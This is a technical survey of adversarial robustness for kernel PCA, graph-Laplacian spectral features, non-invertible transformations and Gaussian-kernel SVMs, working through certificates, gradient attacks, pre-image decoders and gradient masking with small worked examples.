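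Certificates also exist for related models. *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (Smith, Grosse and colleagues, 2019) bounds the damage an attack can do to a Gaussian process classifier, a probabilistic model that also uses a kernel. The bound holds for every possible input, but it only covers attacks that change one confident classification into a different confident one.

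### Rescaling the components weakens the guarantee

Many pipelines divide each feature by its standard deviation before training a classifier. On the training data, component j of kernel PCA has variance λⱼ/m, so this step multiplies it by √(m/λⱼ). With the Gaussian kernel that factor is always above 1, and it is largest for the last component kept. The guaranteed radius becomes

$$r(x) = \sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_q}{m}}\;\frac{|s(x)|}{\|w\|},$$

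where w now stands for the weights on the rescaled features.

Rescaling a single component doesn't change the certified radius, because the score and the sensitivity grow by the same factor. The radius can shrink when the classifier relies on several components of unequal variance. Suppose two components have standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.05, and an input lies one standard deviation out along each. A classifier with b = 0 and equal weights on the original components has a certified radius of (0.5 + 0.05)σ/√2, or 0.39σ. With equal weights on the rescaled components, its score is 2, but the equivalent weights on the original components are 2 and 20. The radius is then 2σ/√404, or 0.10σ, even if the defender applies the bound to the original components, which gives the best result. Whitening causes the same problem in linear PCA.

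### Why there is no exact attack

With a linear map and a linear classifier, the score is a linear function of the pixels, and dividing it by the length of the combined weight vector gives the smallest successful change. With kernel PCA, the score of a linear classifier is

$$s(x) = c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \beta_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \beta_i = \sum_{j=1}^{q} w_j\,\alpha_{ij}.$$

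This sum has m terms, each a hill or hollow centred on a different training input. The attacker needs the nearest point where the sum crosses zero, but no general formula solves that equation. The problem is also not convex, so a search can stop at a boundary point that isn't the nearest.

Even in the two-point example, an attacker who follows the slope of z can miss the nearest boundary. Suppose the classifier assigns an input to the first class if z is above 0.3. That class is then the interval from about −2.36 to −0.34. An attacker who starts at −1.3 and moves in the direction in which z falls will go left and cross the boundary after 1.06. The right boundary is only 0.96 away, but z peaks near −1.2, so the attacker would have to increase z before reaching it.

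If the attacker could move φ(x) freely within the feature space, the shortest distance to the boundary would be exactly |s(x)|/‖w‖, as in the linear case. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, use this to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training of kernel models. They replace the worst change to the input, which is generally intractable, with the worst change in the feature space, which has a closed form. An attacker who can move φ(x) anywhere within a given distance is at least as strong as one who can only move it that far by changing the input, so a model that withstands the first also withstands the second.

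However, the freely moving attacker may end up at a point that no input can reach. In the two-point example, with the boundary back at 0, the nearest point on the boundary is the midpoint between φ(−1) and φ(1), at a distance of 0.658. Since k(x, x) = 1, φ(x) has length 1 for every input x, but the midpoint has length 0.753, so no input maps to it. The real attacker has to follow the curve of reachable points to φ(0), which is 0.887 from φ(−1). This accounts for part of the gap between the certificate and the truth.

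*Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008) states that, for kernels that depend only on distance, input attacks and feature-space attacks match exactly if the feature-space budget equals the distance an input change can produce. The example shows that the feature-space attack gives only an upper limit on the effect of the input attack. An input change of 1 alters the score at −1 by at most 0.658, whereas a free move in feature space of the matching length, 0.887, alters it by 0.887.

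Without an exact attack, researchers have to rely on certificates and attack experiments, and the gap between the two can be wide. Even in the simplest example, the basic certificate at σ = 0.1 leaves perturbation sizes between 0.07 and 1 undecided.

### The gradient of a component

The lack of a formula does not stop an attacker from searching, because the map is smooth. Differentiating the Gaussian kernel gives the gradient of a component:

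$$\nabla z_j(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_{ij}\,k(x_i,x)\,(x_i - x).$$

Each term points from the input towards a training input, or away from it if the weight is negative, and nearby training inputs count most. An attacker who has the training inputs, the weights and σ can calculate all of this. The chain rule then carries the gradient of any differentiable classifier back to the pixels:

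$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j=1}^{q} \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}\,\nabla z_j(x).$$

This is all PGD needs. Kernel PCA involves no rounding or random choice, so an ordinary white-box attack can differentiate through it without the kind of smooth substitute that JPEG compression requires. Yadav and colleagues attack other kernel models this way, using a version of PGD with an adaptive step size.

The gradient is still a poorer guide than in the linear case. In the two-point example with σ = 1, the slope of z is −0.206 at −1 and −0.922 at 0. An attacker who assumed that the slope at −1 stayed constant would estimate the distance to the boundary as 0.658/0.206, or about 3.2, when it is really 1. Taking several steps corrects the error, since the slope steepens on the way. (With a narrow kernel the slope can be so close to zero that a search doesn't get started.)

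### From components back to an image

A defender who trains a new classifier on the components can use z directly, but purification requires turning the components back into pixels. In linear PCA this takes one matrix multiplication. In kernel PCA, the kept components specify a point in the feature space, and the defender must solve the pre-image problem, which is to find an input x̂ whose φ(x̂) is that point.

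Usually there is no such input. Mika, Schölkopf and colleagues (1998), in *Kernel PCA and De-Noising in Feature Spaces*, explain that the feature space of the Gaussian kernel contains every weighted sum of Gaussian bumps, whereas an input corresponds to a single bump. The midpoint in the example is two half-height bumps, one at −1 and one at +1. Mika and colleagues therefore look for the input whose φ(x̂) comes closest to the target. Setting the gradient of the distance to zero gives a rule that they apply repeatedly until x̂ settles:

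$$\hat x_{t+1} = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_i\,k(\hat x_t, x_i)\,x_i}{\sum_i \gamma_i\,k(\hat x_t, x_i)}, \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{1}{m} + \sum_{j=1}^{q} z_j\,\alpha_{ij}.$$

(Mika and colleagues leave out the 1/m by assuming that the data are already centred in the feature space. *SNR-enhanced diffusion MRI with structure-preserving low-rank denoising in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2020) includes the centring terms.)

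Each new estimate is a weighted average of the training inputs, though some weights can be negative. If the denominator comes close to zero, the iteration becomes unstable, and Mika and colleagues restart it from a different starting point. The result can depend on the starting point. For the midpoint target at σ = 1, the iteration always ends at 0. At σ = 0.1, it ends at −1 from any negative start and at +1 from any positive one, and both points are equally close to the target.

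A defender can avoid the iteration by training a regression model to predict an input's pixels from its components, using the training inputs, for which both are known. Schölkopf and colleagues suggested this in 1998, and Bakir and colleagues later did it with kernel ridge regression, a standard method for fitting smooth functions. *Deep Kernelized Autoencoders* (2017) used the method of Bakir and colleagues to remove noise from MNIST digits, but only for 5s and 6s, because it was hard to find one kernel width that suited all ten digits.

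N'konzi and Klus (2026), in *Solving the pre-image problem in kernel PCA*, gave a closed-form decoder:

$$\hat x = \bar x + \sum_{j=1}^{q} z_j\,\tilde X \alpha_j.$$

Here x̄ is the average training input and X̃ is the matrix whose columns are the training inputs minus that average. Each component contributes a fixed image, X̃αⱼ, multiplied by the component's value, so the decoder is linear in the components. The whole purifier is not linear in the input, because z depends on x through the kernel. N'konzi and Klus prove that the formula exactly reproduces the training inputs when the defender keeps all the components, that it matches ordinary PCA when the kernel is linear, and that no decoder of the form x̄ + Wz has a smaller squared error on the training data.

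They also found that the learned map can fail. They took points from two nested circles, kept all the components, and rebuilt the points with each method. Scikit-learn's version of the learned regression map put some points on the wrong circle, while the closed-form decoder kept the circles apart. If the circles were two classes, a purifier using that map would cause errors even without an attack. But the learned map did better in other tests. On clean 256-pixel digits, with a wide Gaussian kernel and 50 components, its mean squared error was 0.0031, against 0.0055 for the closed form.

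An attacker can easily differentiate the closed-form decoder, since its derivative with respect to the components is the matrix of fixed images. The regression map is nearly as easy to differentiate because it is an explicit sum of kernel functions. The iteration takes more work. Each step is smooth, so an attacker can differentiate through all the steps or apply the implicit function theorem at the point where x̂ settles, but restarts can make the output jump. To avoid this, an attacker could compute gradients through the closed-form decoder instead and then test the resulting input on the real system.

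Purifying an input can move it further from the original. In the two-point example with σ = 1, suppose an attacker moves −1 to −0.5. The iteration returns −0.94, which undoes most of the change, and the closed-form decoder returns −0.65. Near the boundary, however, both methods increase the difference between inputs. The iteration sends −0.1 to −0.67 and +0.1 to +0.67, so a difference of 0.2 becomes 1.34. The closed-form decoder increases the same difference to 0.28. A linear projection never increases a difference. Because the iteration pulls inputs towards the training data, if an attacker gets an input just past the midpoint, the purifier moves it further into the wrong class.

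Mika and colleagues saw the same pull towards typical examples in real digits. With only a few components, kernel PCA and linear PCA rebuilt a handwritten 3 in nearly the same way. With more components, linear PCA reproduced that particular 3, while kernel PCA produced a more standard one. This helped kernel PCA clean up noisy digits. When each method used its best number of components, linear PCA's squared distance from the clean original was 1.6 times that of kernel PCA for Gaussian noise and 1.2 times for randomly flipped pixels.

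The advantage probably depends on the kernel width. Mika and colleagues' setting corresponds to σ = 8, while N'konzi and Klus used σ = 40 on digits from the same collection. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, no two of these digits can be more than 32 apart, so a kernel with σ = 40 gives every pair a high similarity and is close to linear. In N'konzi and Klus's experiment, the closed-form decoder had a mean squared error of 0.017 with both the Gaussian and the linear kernel, at a noise level of 0.25 with 50 components. The two studies differ in other ways, including how they trained the map, but the result fits the table above. A wide kernel has a tight certificate because it behaves much like linear PCA.

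### What dropping components removes

Keeping q components splits every change in φ(x) into a part along those components, which the classifier receives, and a remainder, which is discarded. This works well against random noise, which spreads over all directions. With linear PCA, keeping 32 of 256 directions removes on average seven eighths of the squared length of random noise, but nothing from the exact attack. Kernel PCA has a similar limitation, because the gradient of the whole system combines only the gradients of the kept components and so points in directions that the projection keeps.

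The remainder is also harder to identify than in linear PCA, where the discarded directions are the same for every input and moving any distance along them has no effect. In kernel PCA, each of the q components has its own gradient at a given input, so if the input has d pixels and q is smaller than d, a very small move in any of at least d − q directions leaves every component unchanged. These directions vary from input to input, and a longer move along one of them usually changes the components.

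If the two training points lie in a plane at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), an attacker can leave the data surface by moving an input vertically. Linear PCA keeps only the horizontal coordinate, so vertical moves have no effect. With the Gaussian kernel, moving an input up by h increases its distance from both training points, which multiplies the component by exp(−h²/2σ²). This factor is almost 1 for very small h. But if σ = 1 and the classifier's threshold is 0.3, moving (−1, 0) up by 1.25 reduces the component from 0.658 to 0.3 and flips the label. A horizontal move of only 0.66 also flips it, so kernel PCA makes the vertical attack less attractive but, unlike linear PCA, does not prevent it.

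When q is at least as large as d, every small change to the input may alter the value of at least one component. Mika and colleagues got their best results on noisy 256-pixel digits with 512 components for Gaussian noise and 256 for flipped pixels, compared with 32 for linear PCA. Kernel PCA had nearly as many components available as there were training digits, so a defender who copied those settings would discard most of them, but could still keep enough for the classifier to detect any small change to the image.

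## Two theoretical arguments: stable spectral features and maps that cannot be inverted

The stability bound for kernel PCA depends on the kernel width and does not account for how the data are arranged. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) constructs nonlinear features whose guarantee comes from that arrangement. Its theorem is sound but covers less than a defender needs. *Using Non-invertible Data Transformations to Build Adversarial-Robust Neural Networks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2016) argues that attackers cannot get past a transformation they cannot invert. This argument fails because an attacker does not have to invert the transformation.

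### Features from a graph of neighbours

Garg and colleagues look for a single feature rather than a classifier, where a feature is a function that assigns a number to each of n data points. The numbers should change little when an attacker moves the points, but they must also vary between points, because a constant function would be useless despite being perfectly robust. They therefore require the n values to average zero and their squares to sum to 1. They call a feature (ε, δ)-robust if moving every data point by up to ε changes the vector of n values by at most δ in ℓ2 norm.

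The construction starts with a graph that joins any two data points at a distance of T or less. The graph's Laplacian is the matrix L = D − A, where A has a 1 for every joined pair and D lists each point's number of neighbours along its diagonal. For any list v of n numbers,

$$v^\top L v = \sum_{\text{joined pairs } i,j} (v_i - v_j)^2.$$

A constant list makes this sum zero, so the smallest eigenvalue of L is zero. The eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, minimises the sum among the lists that meet the two requirements. Its entries are the feature values, and they tend to be similar for neighbouring points, which is roughly what robustness requires. The next few eigenvectors supply more such features.

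### The stability theorem

If two points each move by up to ε, the distance between them changes by at most 2ε. Garg and colleagues therefore compare two graphs of the original data, a strict one with threshold T − 2ε and a loose one with threshold T + 2ε. Write λ⁻ for the eigenvalues of the strict graph and λ⁺ for those of the loose one. Their first theorem states that if an attacker turns the dataset X into X′ by moving each point at most ε, then

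$$\|F(X) - F(X')\|^2 \le 8\cdot\frac{\lambda_2^+ - \lambda_2^-}{\lambda_3^- - \lambda_2^-},$$

apart from a possible flip of all the signs at once. The feature is stable if λ₂ barely depends on the threshold and the strict graph has a large gap between its second and third eigenvalues.

The proof is short. The graph of the altered data contains every edge of the strict graph and no edge that the loose graph lacks. Its second eigenvector u therefore has a sum of squared differences of at most λ₂⁺ over the strict graph's edges. Split u into a part of length α along the strict graph's own second eigenvector and a part of length β perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part contributes at least β²λ₃⁻, so

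$$\alpha^2\lambda_2^- + \beta^2\lambda_3^- \le \lambda_2^+.$$

Since α² + β² = 1, β² is at most the ratio in the theorem. The same bound holds for the unaltered data, so both eigenvectors are close to the strict graph's eigenvector and therefore to each other.

Two unit vectors are never more than √2 apart if we can flip the sign of one, so the bound is informative only when the ratio is below a quarter. The gap in the denominator matters because the second eigenvector is not well defined when the gap is zero. For example, if the strict graph falls into three separate pieces, λ₂⁻ and λ₃⁻ are both zero. The eigenvector may then separate the first piece from the other two, separate the second from the other two, or mix these, and a tiny change to the data can switch between them. An outlier with no neighbours counts as a piece, so the bound is useless for data with two clean clusters and one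 such outlier.

A second theorem deals with this by using k eigenvectors together. It bounds the square of their joint movement, up to an invertible linear map, by

$$8k\cdot\frac{\lambda_{k+1}^+ - \lambda_2^-}{\lambda_{k+2}^- - \lambda_2^-}.$$

For three well-separated clusters and k = 2, the bound is zero.

### Two clusters

Suppose the data form two clusters. Points in the same cluster are at most 4ε apart, points in different clusters are at least 10ε apart, and T is 6ε. After an attack, points in the same cluster are at most 6ε apart, so they remain joined, and points in different clusters are at least 8ε apart, so they remain separate. The graph has the same two pieces before and after the attack, and the feature takes one constant value on each. In the theorem, λ₂⁺, λ₂⁻ and the bound are all zero.

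Garg and colleagues give the two values as 1/√n and −1/√n, which is right for clusters of equal size. With 90 points in one cluster and 10 in the other, the values are 0.033 and −0.3.

The bound weakens gradually as the clusters move closer together. Suppose each cluster has 50 points, and 10 of the 2,500 pairs that straddle the clusters are only 7ε apart. The loose graph joins those 10 pairs, and each adds at most (0.1 + 0.1)² = 0.04 to the sum, so λ₂⁺ is at most 0.4. The strict graph joins every pair within a cluster, so λ₃⁻ is 50. The ratio λ₂⁺/λ₃⁻ is therefore at most 0.008, and the vector of feature values, which has length 1, moves by at most 0.25.

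Garg and colleagues also give an example in which the method succeeds and others struggle. Each class lies on one of two concentric high-dimensional spheres. Two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart, so connecting points closer than a threshold slightly above √2 links those on the inner sphere, which has radius 1, and leaves those on the outer sphere isolated. With high probability, the resulting features separate the spheres almost perfectly, even under attack. A nearest-neighbour classifier fails on the same data because points on the outer sphere are generally closer to the inner sphere than to each other. The example suits the method unusually well because a single distance threshold is enough to distinguish the classes.

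### When no feature is robust

Another theorem runs in the opposite direction. Suppose some feature F*, built by any method and meeting the same two requirements, is (ε, δ)-robust. Then the spectral feature with threshold 2ε/3 is (ε/6, δ′)-robust, up to sign, where

$$\left(\frac{\delta'}{\delta}\right)^2 = \frac{8\,(d_\varepsilon + 1)}{\gamma}.$$

Here d_ε is the largest number of neighbours that any point has within distance ε, and γ is the gap between the second and third eigenvalues of the graph with threshold ε/3. By the theorem's contrapositive, if changes of ε/6 can move the spectral feature by more than δ′, then changes of ε can move every feature of comparable variance by more than δ. In that case, the instability comes from the data rather than the choice of feature.

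An attacker with a budget of ε can replace any point with another within ε of it. A robust feature must therefore give neighbouring points similar values, and the spectral feature does this best.

The result is loose. With at most 10 neighbours and a gap of 1, δ′ is 9.4 times δ, and the guarantee for the spectral feature covers only a sixth of the budget. The gap is also zero if the data form more than two connected pieces at a spacing of ε/3, and avoiding this takes a very dense sample. Garg and colleagues used a threshold of 9 for their graph of MNIST digits. Setting 2ε/3 equal to 9 gives ε = 13.5, whereas their attacks on pairs of digits had an ℓ2 budget of 1. They call the bound mainly of theoretical interest because many practical settings would need an extremely large dataset. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) shows how large such requirements can be. It proves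 that, for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.125 and well-separated classes, about 39 million training points are sufficient for 99% robust accuracy in 10 dimensions and about 41 trillion in 20. It also proves that some tasks require exponentially many.

### The connection with kernel PCA

Kernel PCA also takes eigenvectors of a matrix of similarities between data points. Ham, Lee and colleagues (2003) showed in *A kernel view of the dimensionality reduction of manifolds* that using the eigenvectors of a graph Laplacian with the smallest eigenvalues amounts to kernel PCA on the Laplacian's pseudo-inverse. The pseudo-inverse has the same eigenvectors but inverts their nonzero eigenvalues, so the smallest of these become the largest. As a kernel, it measures the similarity of two points by how quickly a random walk on the graph travels from one to the other and back. Unlike the Gaussian kernel, it is defined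 only for the training points, and each similarity depends on all the other points.

One version that Garg and colleagues tested is even closer to kernel PCA. It replaces the threshold with a Gaussian kernel (σ ≈ 2.2), giving every pair of points a weight of exp(−0.1‖x − y‖²). It also uses a scaled Laplacian, which divides each weight by the square root of the product of the two points' total weights. Bengio, Delalleau and colleagues (2004), in *Learning Eigenfunctions Links Spectral Embedding and Kernel PCA*, treat this division as the counterpart of centring in kernel PCA. The main remaining difference is that kernel PCA gives its leading components more variance, while the spectral features all have the same length, much like kernel PCA components after rescaling.

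### What the theorems do not cover

None of these theorems uses labels, so a feature can be perfectly stable without being useful for classification. For example, it might separate thick handwriting from thin, which doesn't help distinguish a 4 from a 9. Garg and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments to show that their features carry useful information. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) takes labels into account by using the trained classifier's weights to define a learned feature's robustness separately for each class.

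New inputs are a second difficulty because an eigenvector has entries only for points already in the graph. Garg and colleagues add each new input to the graph and recompute the eigenvector, choosing the sign that best matches the training data. They prove a version of the stability theorem for this procedure, with a factor of 72 in place of 8. This version requires a large training set and a large typical eigenvalue gap, and it allows exceptions for up to 5% of inputs. Only the new input's edges can change, which helps keep the numerator small. But with 10,000 training points, a typical feature value is about 0.01, so the eigenvalue ratio must fall to about 1.4 millionths before the bound rules out a change of that size.

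The procedure is also slow because each input needs its distance to every training point and a new eigenvector computation. *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (2025) notes that computing every eigenvector is impractical for large graphs, though iterative methods can approximate just the few that matter. Bengio and colleagues offer a faster method, the Nyström formula, which, like kernel PCA, handles a new input using only its kernel scores with the training points. Garg and colleagues' theorem does not cover features computed this way.

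Stable features do not guarantee a stable classifier. A linear classifier may need large weights to use feature values around 0.01, and large weights magnify any change in the features. The theorem for several eigenvectors also allows an arbitrary invertible linear map between the old features and the new ones. Retraining the classifier would compensate for this map, but a deployed classifier has fixed weights, so the map could change its predictions.

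### Tests on digits

Garg and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 20 spectral features of 10,000 MNIST digits and tested it on 1,000 more. They built one graph from all 11,000 images. Differentiating through the distances and the eigenvector computation would have taken a huge amount of computation, so they used a transfer attack, computing the adversarial images on a small network that they had adversarially trained with PGD.

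The features from the weighted graph beat that network at large enough perturbations, and they beat the features from the thresholded graph. But the attack was aimed at the network, which gave the spectral features an advantage. Garg and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept, and admit that stronger attacks might lower their figures and that an adversarially trained convolutional network might do better.

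A stronger attack looks feasible, because the Nyström formula for the weighted graph is an explicit, smooth function of the pixels. An attacker could calculate gradients through it with little computation and try the resulting images on the real system. Nobody appears to have published such an attack.

Garg and colleagues also compared their theory with the robustness of ordinary adversarially trained networks. For each of the 45 pairs of digits, they computed the quantity in their stability bound and trained a small network to tell the two digits apart. After they removed one outlier, the bound correlated at 0.52 with the network's error under attack, so it accounts for about a quarter of the variation in error between pairs. Later researchers have also used Laplacians to measure robustness. *SPADE* (2021) introduced a score that compares the neighbour graph of a model's inputs with that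 of its outputs, and *Mitigating the Impact of Noisy Edges on Graph-Based Algorithms* (2024) uses this score to find the data points most vulnerable to attack.

### The argument from non-invertibility

Wang and colleagues reasoned that an attacker follows gradients from a network's output back to its input, so a defender should block that path with a transformation. The attacker could still find adversarial values for the transformed features, but would then have to turn them back into an image. Wang and colleagues call a transformation non-invertible if this step is computationally intractable or produces large errors.

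They reject PCA by this standard. They reduced digits to 100 components, computed adversarial changes to the components and mapped the results back to images. An ordinary network misclassified 66% of those images.

Their first replacement is a noisy linear map,

$$z = Cx + \omega,$$

where some rows of C are principal components, the rest form a matrix with highly correlated columns, and ω is random Gaussian noise. The correlation and the noise make it hard to estimate x from z.

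The other replacement is nonlinear. Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, had introduced a method called DrLIM, which trains a network G on pairs of inputs. If D is the distance between the two outputs, the loss for a pair is

$$\tfrac12 D^2 \;\text{ if the inputs are similar,} \qquad \tfrac12 \max(0,\, m - D)^2 \;\text{ if they are not.}$$

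Training pulls similar inputs together and pushes dissimilar ones apart until they are at least m from each other. Wang and colleagues counted two digits as similar if they had the same label. They used a convolutional network for G, reduced each image to 30 features and trained a classifier on those.

The table lists error rates on clean digits and on adversarial digits, which Wang and colleagues generated by applying the fast gradient sign method to an ordinary network.

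| Model | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | not given | 89.81% |
| Adversarially trained network | 2.13% | 25.06% |
| Noisy linear map, 25% principal components, noise 0.1 | 2.68% | 27.35% |
| Noisy linear map, 50% principal components, noise 0.3 | 4.27% | 26.09% |
| Noisy linear map, 5% principal components, noise 0.1 | 31.01% | 52.12% |
| DrLIM, five classes | 3.84% | 13.80% |

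DrLIM has the lowest error under attack, but Wang and colleagues trained and tested it on only five of the ten digits, which is an easier task. A bigger problem is that they report no test of DrLIM or the noisy linear map on adversarial digits computed on those models, and rely on a proof instead. When they ran this kind of test on the adversarially trained network, its error rose from 25% to 78%, which they cite as a weakness of adversarial training.

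### Why an attacker does not need the inverse

The proof aims to show that recovering inputs from DrLIM's features is hard. Wang and colleagues assume that G is a linear map W and rewrite the training loss as an optimisation over the difference between two inputs. They note that the result belongs to a class of quadratic problems that is NP-hard, meaning no efficient method is known for solving every problem in the class. They conclude that the nonlinear case must be at least as hard.

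This does not establish hardness even for the linear case. Many easy problems can be written in the form of a hard class, so a proof of hardness has to reduce a known hard problem to this one. For a single pair, the problem is easy. If the inputs are similar, the loss is zero when their difference is zero. If they are dissimilar, the loss is zero for any difference that W maps to a length of at least m, and scaling up almost any vector far enough gives such a difference.

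A valid proof of hardness would not protect the classifier either, because the attacker starts with the original image and has no need to recover it. All the attacker has to know is how small changes to that image affect the output. The chain rule supplies this, as it does for kernel PCA. If z = g(x) are the features and J is the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the pixels,

$$\nabla_x L = J^\top\,\nabla_z L.$$

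For DrLIM, J has 30 rows and 784 columns, so it has no inverse. The formula uses only its transpose, which maps 30 numbers to 784. Hadsell and colleagues train G by back-propagation, and extending that calculation one layer further back gives the gradient with respect to the pixels.

An attacker can know how to change a map's output without being able to recover its input. If g(x) = x₁ + x₂ and the output is 3, the input could have been (1, 2) or (0, 3), but increasing either pixel still raises the output. Similarly, PCA discards most of the components, but the best attack on a linear classifier behind it can be calculated exactly. Ordinary classifiers are non-invertible too. A digit classifier reduces 784 pixels to ten scores, from which nobody can rebuild the image, yet the ordinary network in the table misclassified 90% of the adversarial digits.

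Discarding information may even help the attacker. An attacker who wants to reach particular feature values can use any nearby image that produces them, and with 784 pixels and 30 features there are usually many such images.

Noise does not block the gradient of the linear map, because the derivative of Cx + ω with respect to x is C for any noise ω. The noise does change the point at which the attacker evaluates the classifier's gradient, so the gradient from a single draw may mislead the attacker. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, deal with random defences by averaging the gradient over many draws. They also note that computing gradients through the whole system is often enough to defeat a smooth preprocessing step.

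Wang and colleagues make nearly the same objection to an earlier defence that placed an autoencoder in front of a classifier. They point out that an attacker who knows both parts can attack them as one deeper network. DrLIM and the classifier that follows it also form one deeper network.

DrLIM might still be more robust than an ordinary network, because its training pulls images of the same digit together and could make the features less sensitive to small changes. Testing this would require a white-box attack, and non-invertibility has no bearing on the result.

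No one appears to have published a direct adaptive re-test of either map. Work on the idea continued after the first paper. *Learning Adversary-Resistant Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2016) claims to prove that its defence holds even if the model is fully disclosed, and Guo, Mu and colleagues (2019) returned to the subject in *Building Adversarial Defense with Non-invertible Data Transformations*. The closest published re-test is by Carlini and Wagner, whose white-box attack succeeded against PCA projections that discard most of an image's components. Wang and colleagues would not count PCA as non-invertible, so that result does not directly test their maps. *Mitigating Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks via Denoising and Compression* (2021), which combines dimensionality reduction with denoising, concedes that each of its defences fails on its own against an adaptive white-box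 attack.

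## What a failed attack on a nonlinear map does and does not show

When a white-box attack on a defended classifier fails, either no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget or the attack missed one. A formula can determine which is true if the feature map and the classifier are both linear. If the map is nonlinear, the attacker has to search for an adversarial example, and a failed search doesn't show whether one exists.

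Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between the model's true loss under attack and the loss that particular attack achieves. Nobody can compute the true loss exactly, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound on the gap. One defence they re-tested had 75% accuracy under the original kind of attack and 0% under theirs, so all of its apparent robustness was obscurity.

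When an attack fails even though adversarial examples exist nearby, the usual cause is gradient masking, meaning that the gradients mislead the attack. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that an evaluator in this setting only has to ensure that the gradient with respect to the input is smooth and that following it leads to adversarial examples. Nonlinear transformations can break that condition in several ways.

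### How a transformation spoils the gradient

Discretisation is the clearest case. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearer of two codewords, 0 and 1, and the classifier then computes the score 0.5 − u, where u is the rounded value. A pixel of 0.45 rounds to 0 and gives a score of 0.5. Raising the pixel by slightly more than 0.05 changes the rounded value to 1 and the score to −0.5, which flips the label. But the attacker's gradient at 0.45 is zero, because rounding is flat everywhere except at the jump. Athalye and colleagues call such missing or incorrect gradients "shattered".

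A gradient can also exist but be too small for the computer to store. The smallest positive number in single precision, the 32-bit format that most neural networks use, is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, and some hardware rounds anything below about 10⁻³⁸ to zero. Undefended networks can have this problem too. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. For one image, a network's raw scores for the two classes were about 49 and −49, which gave the wrong class a probability of around 10⁻⁴³. The computer rounded this to zero, and the gradient of the usual loss was also exactly zero.

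Long iterative procedures, such as kernel PCA's pre-image search, have a related problem because the chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the steps. Halving or doubling a small difference at each of 100 steps shrinks or enlarges it by a factor of about 10³⁰. In the two-point example with σ = 0.1, a search that starts from the input returns the training input on the same side of 0. The purifier then behaves like nearest-codeword assignment, with a zero gradient on each side and a jump at 0, even though every step is smooth.

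Random transformations are a further source of masking, because the gradient differs from one call to the next.

### A narrow kernel in the two-point example

Take the training inputs −1 and +1 again, with σ = 0.1 and a classifier that uses the sign of the component z. The boundary is at 0, so the input −1 has an adversarial example at a distance of just over 1. The slope of z at −1 is

$$z'(-1) = -0.707\cdot\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\,e^{-2/\sigma^2} = -141\,e^{-200} \approx -2\times 10^{-85}.$$

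The training input at −1 contributes nothing to this slope because the attacker starts at the top of its bump. The whole slope comes from the other training input, 20 kernel widths away.

In single precision the slope is zero, so a gradient attack never starts. It finds no adversarial example at a budget of 0.5, where none exists, and also misses those that exist at a budget of 1.5. It would fail in the same way if the threshold were 0.01, which would put the boundary only 0.29 away.

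Double precision can store numbers as small as 10⁻⁸⁵, so the computed slope has the correct sign. An attack that uses only the sign, as PGD does in the ℓ∞ norm, moves right and reaches the boundary. An attack whose steps are proportional to the gradient stays where it is. Starting from a random point near −1 gets the attacker off the peak, but from any point left of −1, following the slope leads further left, where z shrinks towards zero and never changes sign.

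### Gradient descent against Gaussian-kernel SVMs

Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, showed the same effect on real data. They attacked Gaussian-kernel SVMs rather than linear classifiers on kernel PCA components, but both compute a score that is a constant plus a weighted sum of bumps centred on training inputs. In the SVM, the training inputs with nonzero weights are the support vectors.

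Their attack repeatedly moved an input in the direction that lowered the score of its class, and it succeeded if the label changed within 30 steps. With more steps it would have succeeded more often, but the changes would have been obvious to a person. They limited the largest change to any one feature at each step, so a small gradient did not by itself mean a small step. The table shows their results for SVMs that separate 3s from 4s in MNIST, with the kernel parameter γ converted to σ by γ = 1/(2σ²).

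| Kernel width σ | Clean accuracy | Attack success on 3s | Predictor for 3s | Attack success on 4s | Predictor for 4s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.07 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4.47 | 99.7% | 94.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3.78 | 99.6% | 76.0% | 96.7% | 98.1% | 99.2% |
| 3.16 | 99.5% | 53.4% | 61.7% | 82.5% | 79.7% |
| 2.00 | 99.5% | 14.8% | 0.29% | 11.8% | 0.4% |
| 1.00 | 99.8% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

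Attack success falls, sometimes abruptly, as the kernel narrows, while clean accuracy hardly changes. When the attacker tried to disguise 1s as 2s, success fell from 90.1% at σ = 2.24 to 36.3% at σ = 2. Han and Rubinstein call this a phase transition and found it in all their two-class tests, which also covered USPS postal digits and a collection of spam and ordinary emails. The change was more gradual on the emails, where success at disguising ordinary messages as spam fell from 61.7% to 9.9% as σ went from 1.58 to 0.07.

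The predictor in the table can be computed without running an attack. For each support vector of one class, Han and Rubinstein measured the distance to the nearest support vector of the other class, and took the share for which this was at most 2/√γ, or 2.83σ. At that distance the kernel has fallen to e⁻⁴, or about 0.018, so the share leaves out support vectors so far from the other class that the kernel between them is close to zero. The predictor is right for the two-point example, where the training inputs are 2 apart. That distance is within the cut-off of 2.83 at σ = 1, where gradient attacks work, and beyond the cut-off of 0.28 at σ = 0.1, where they fail.

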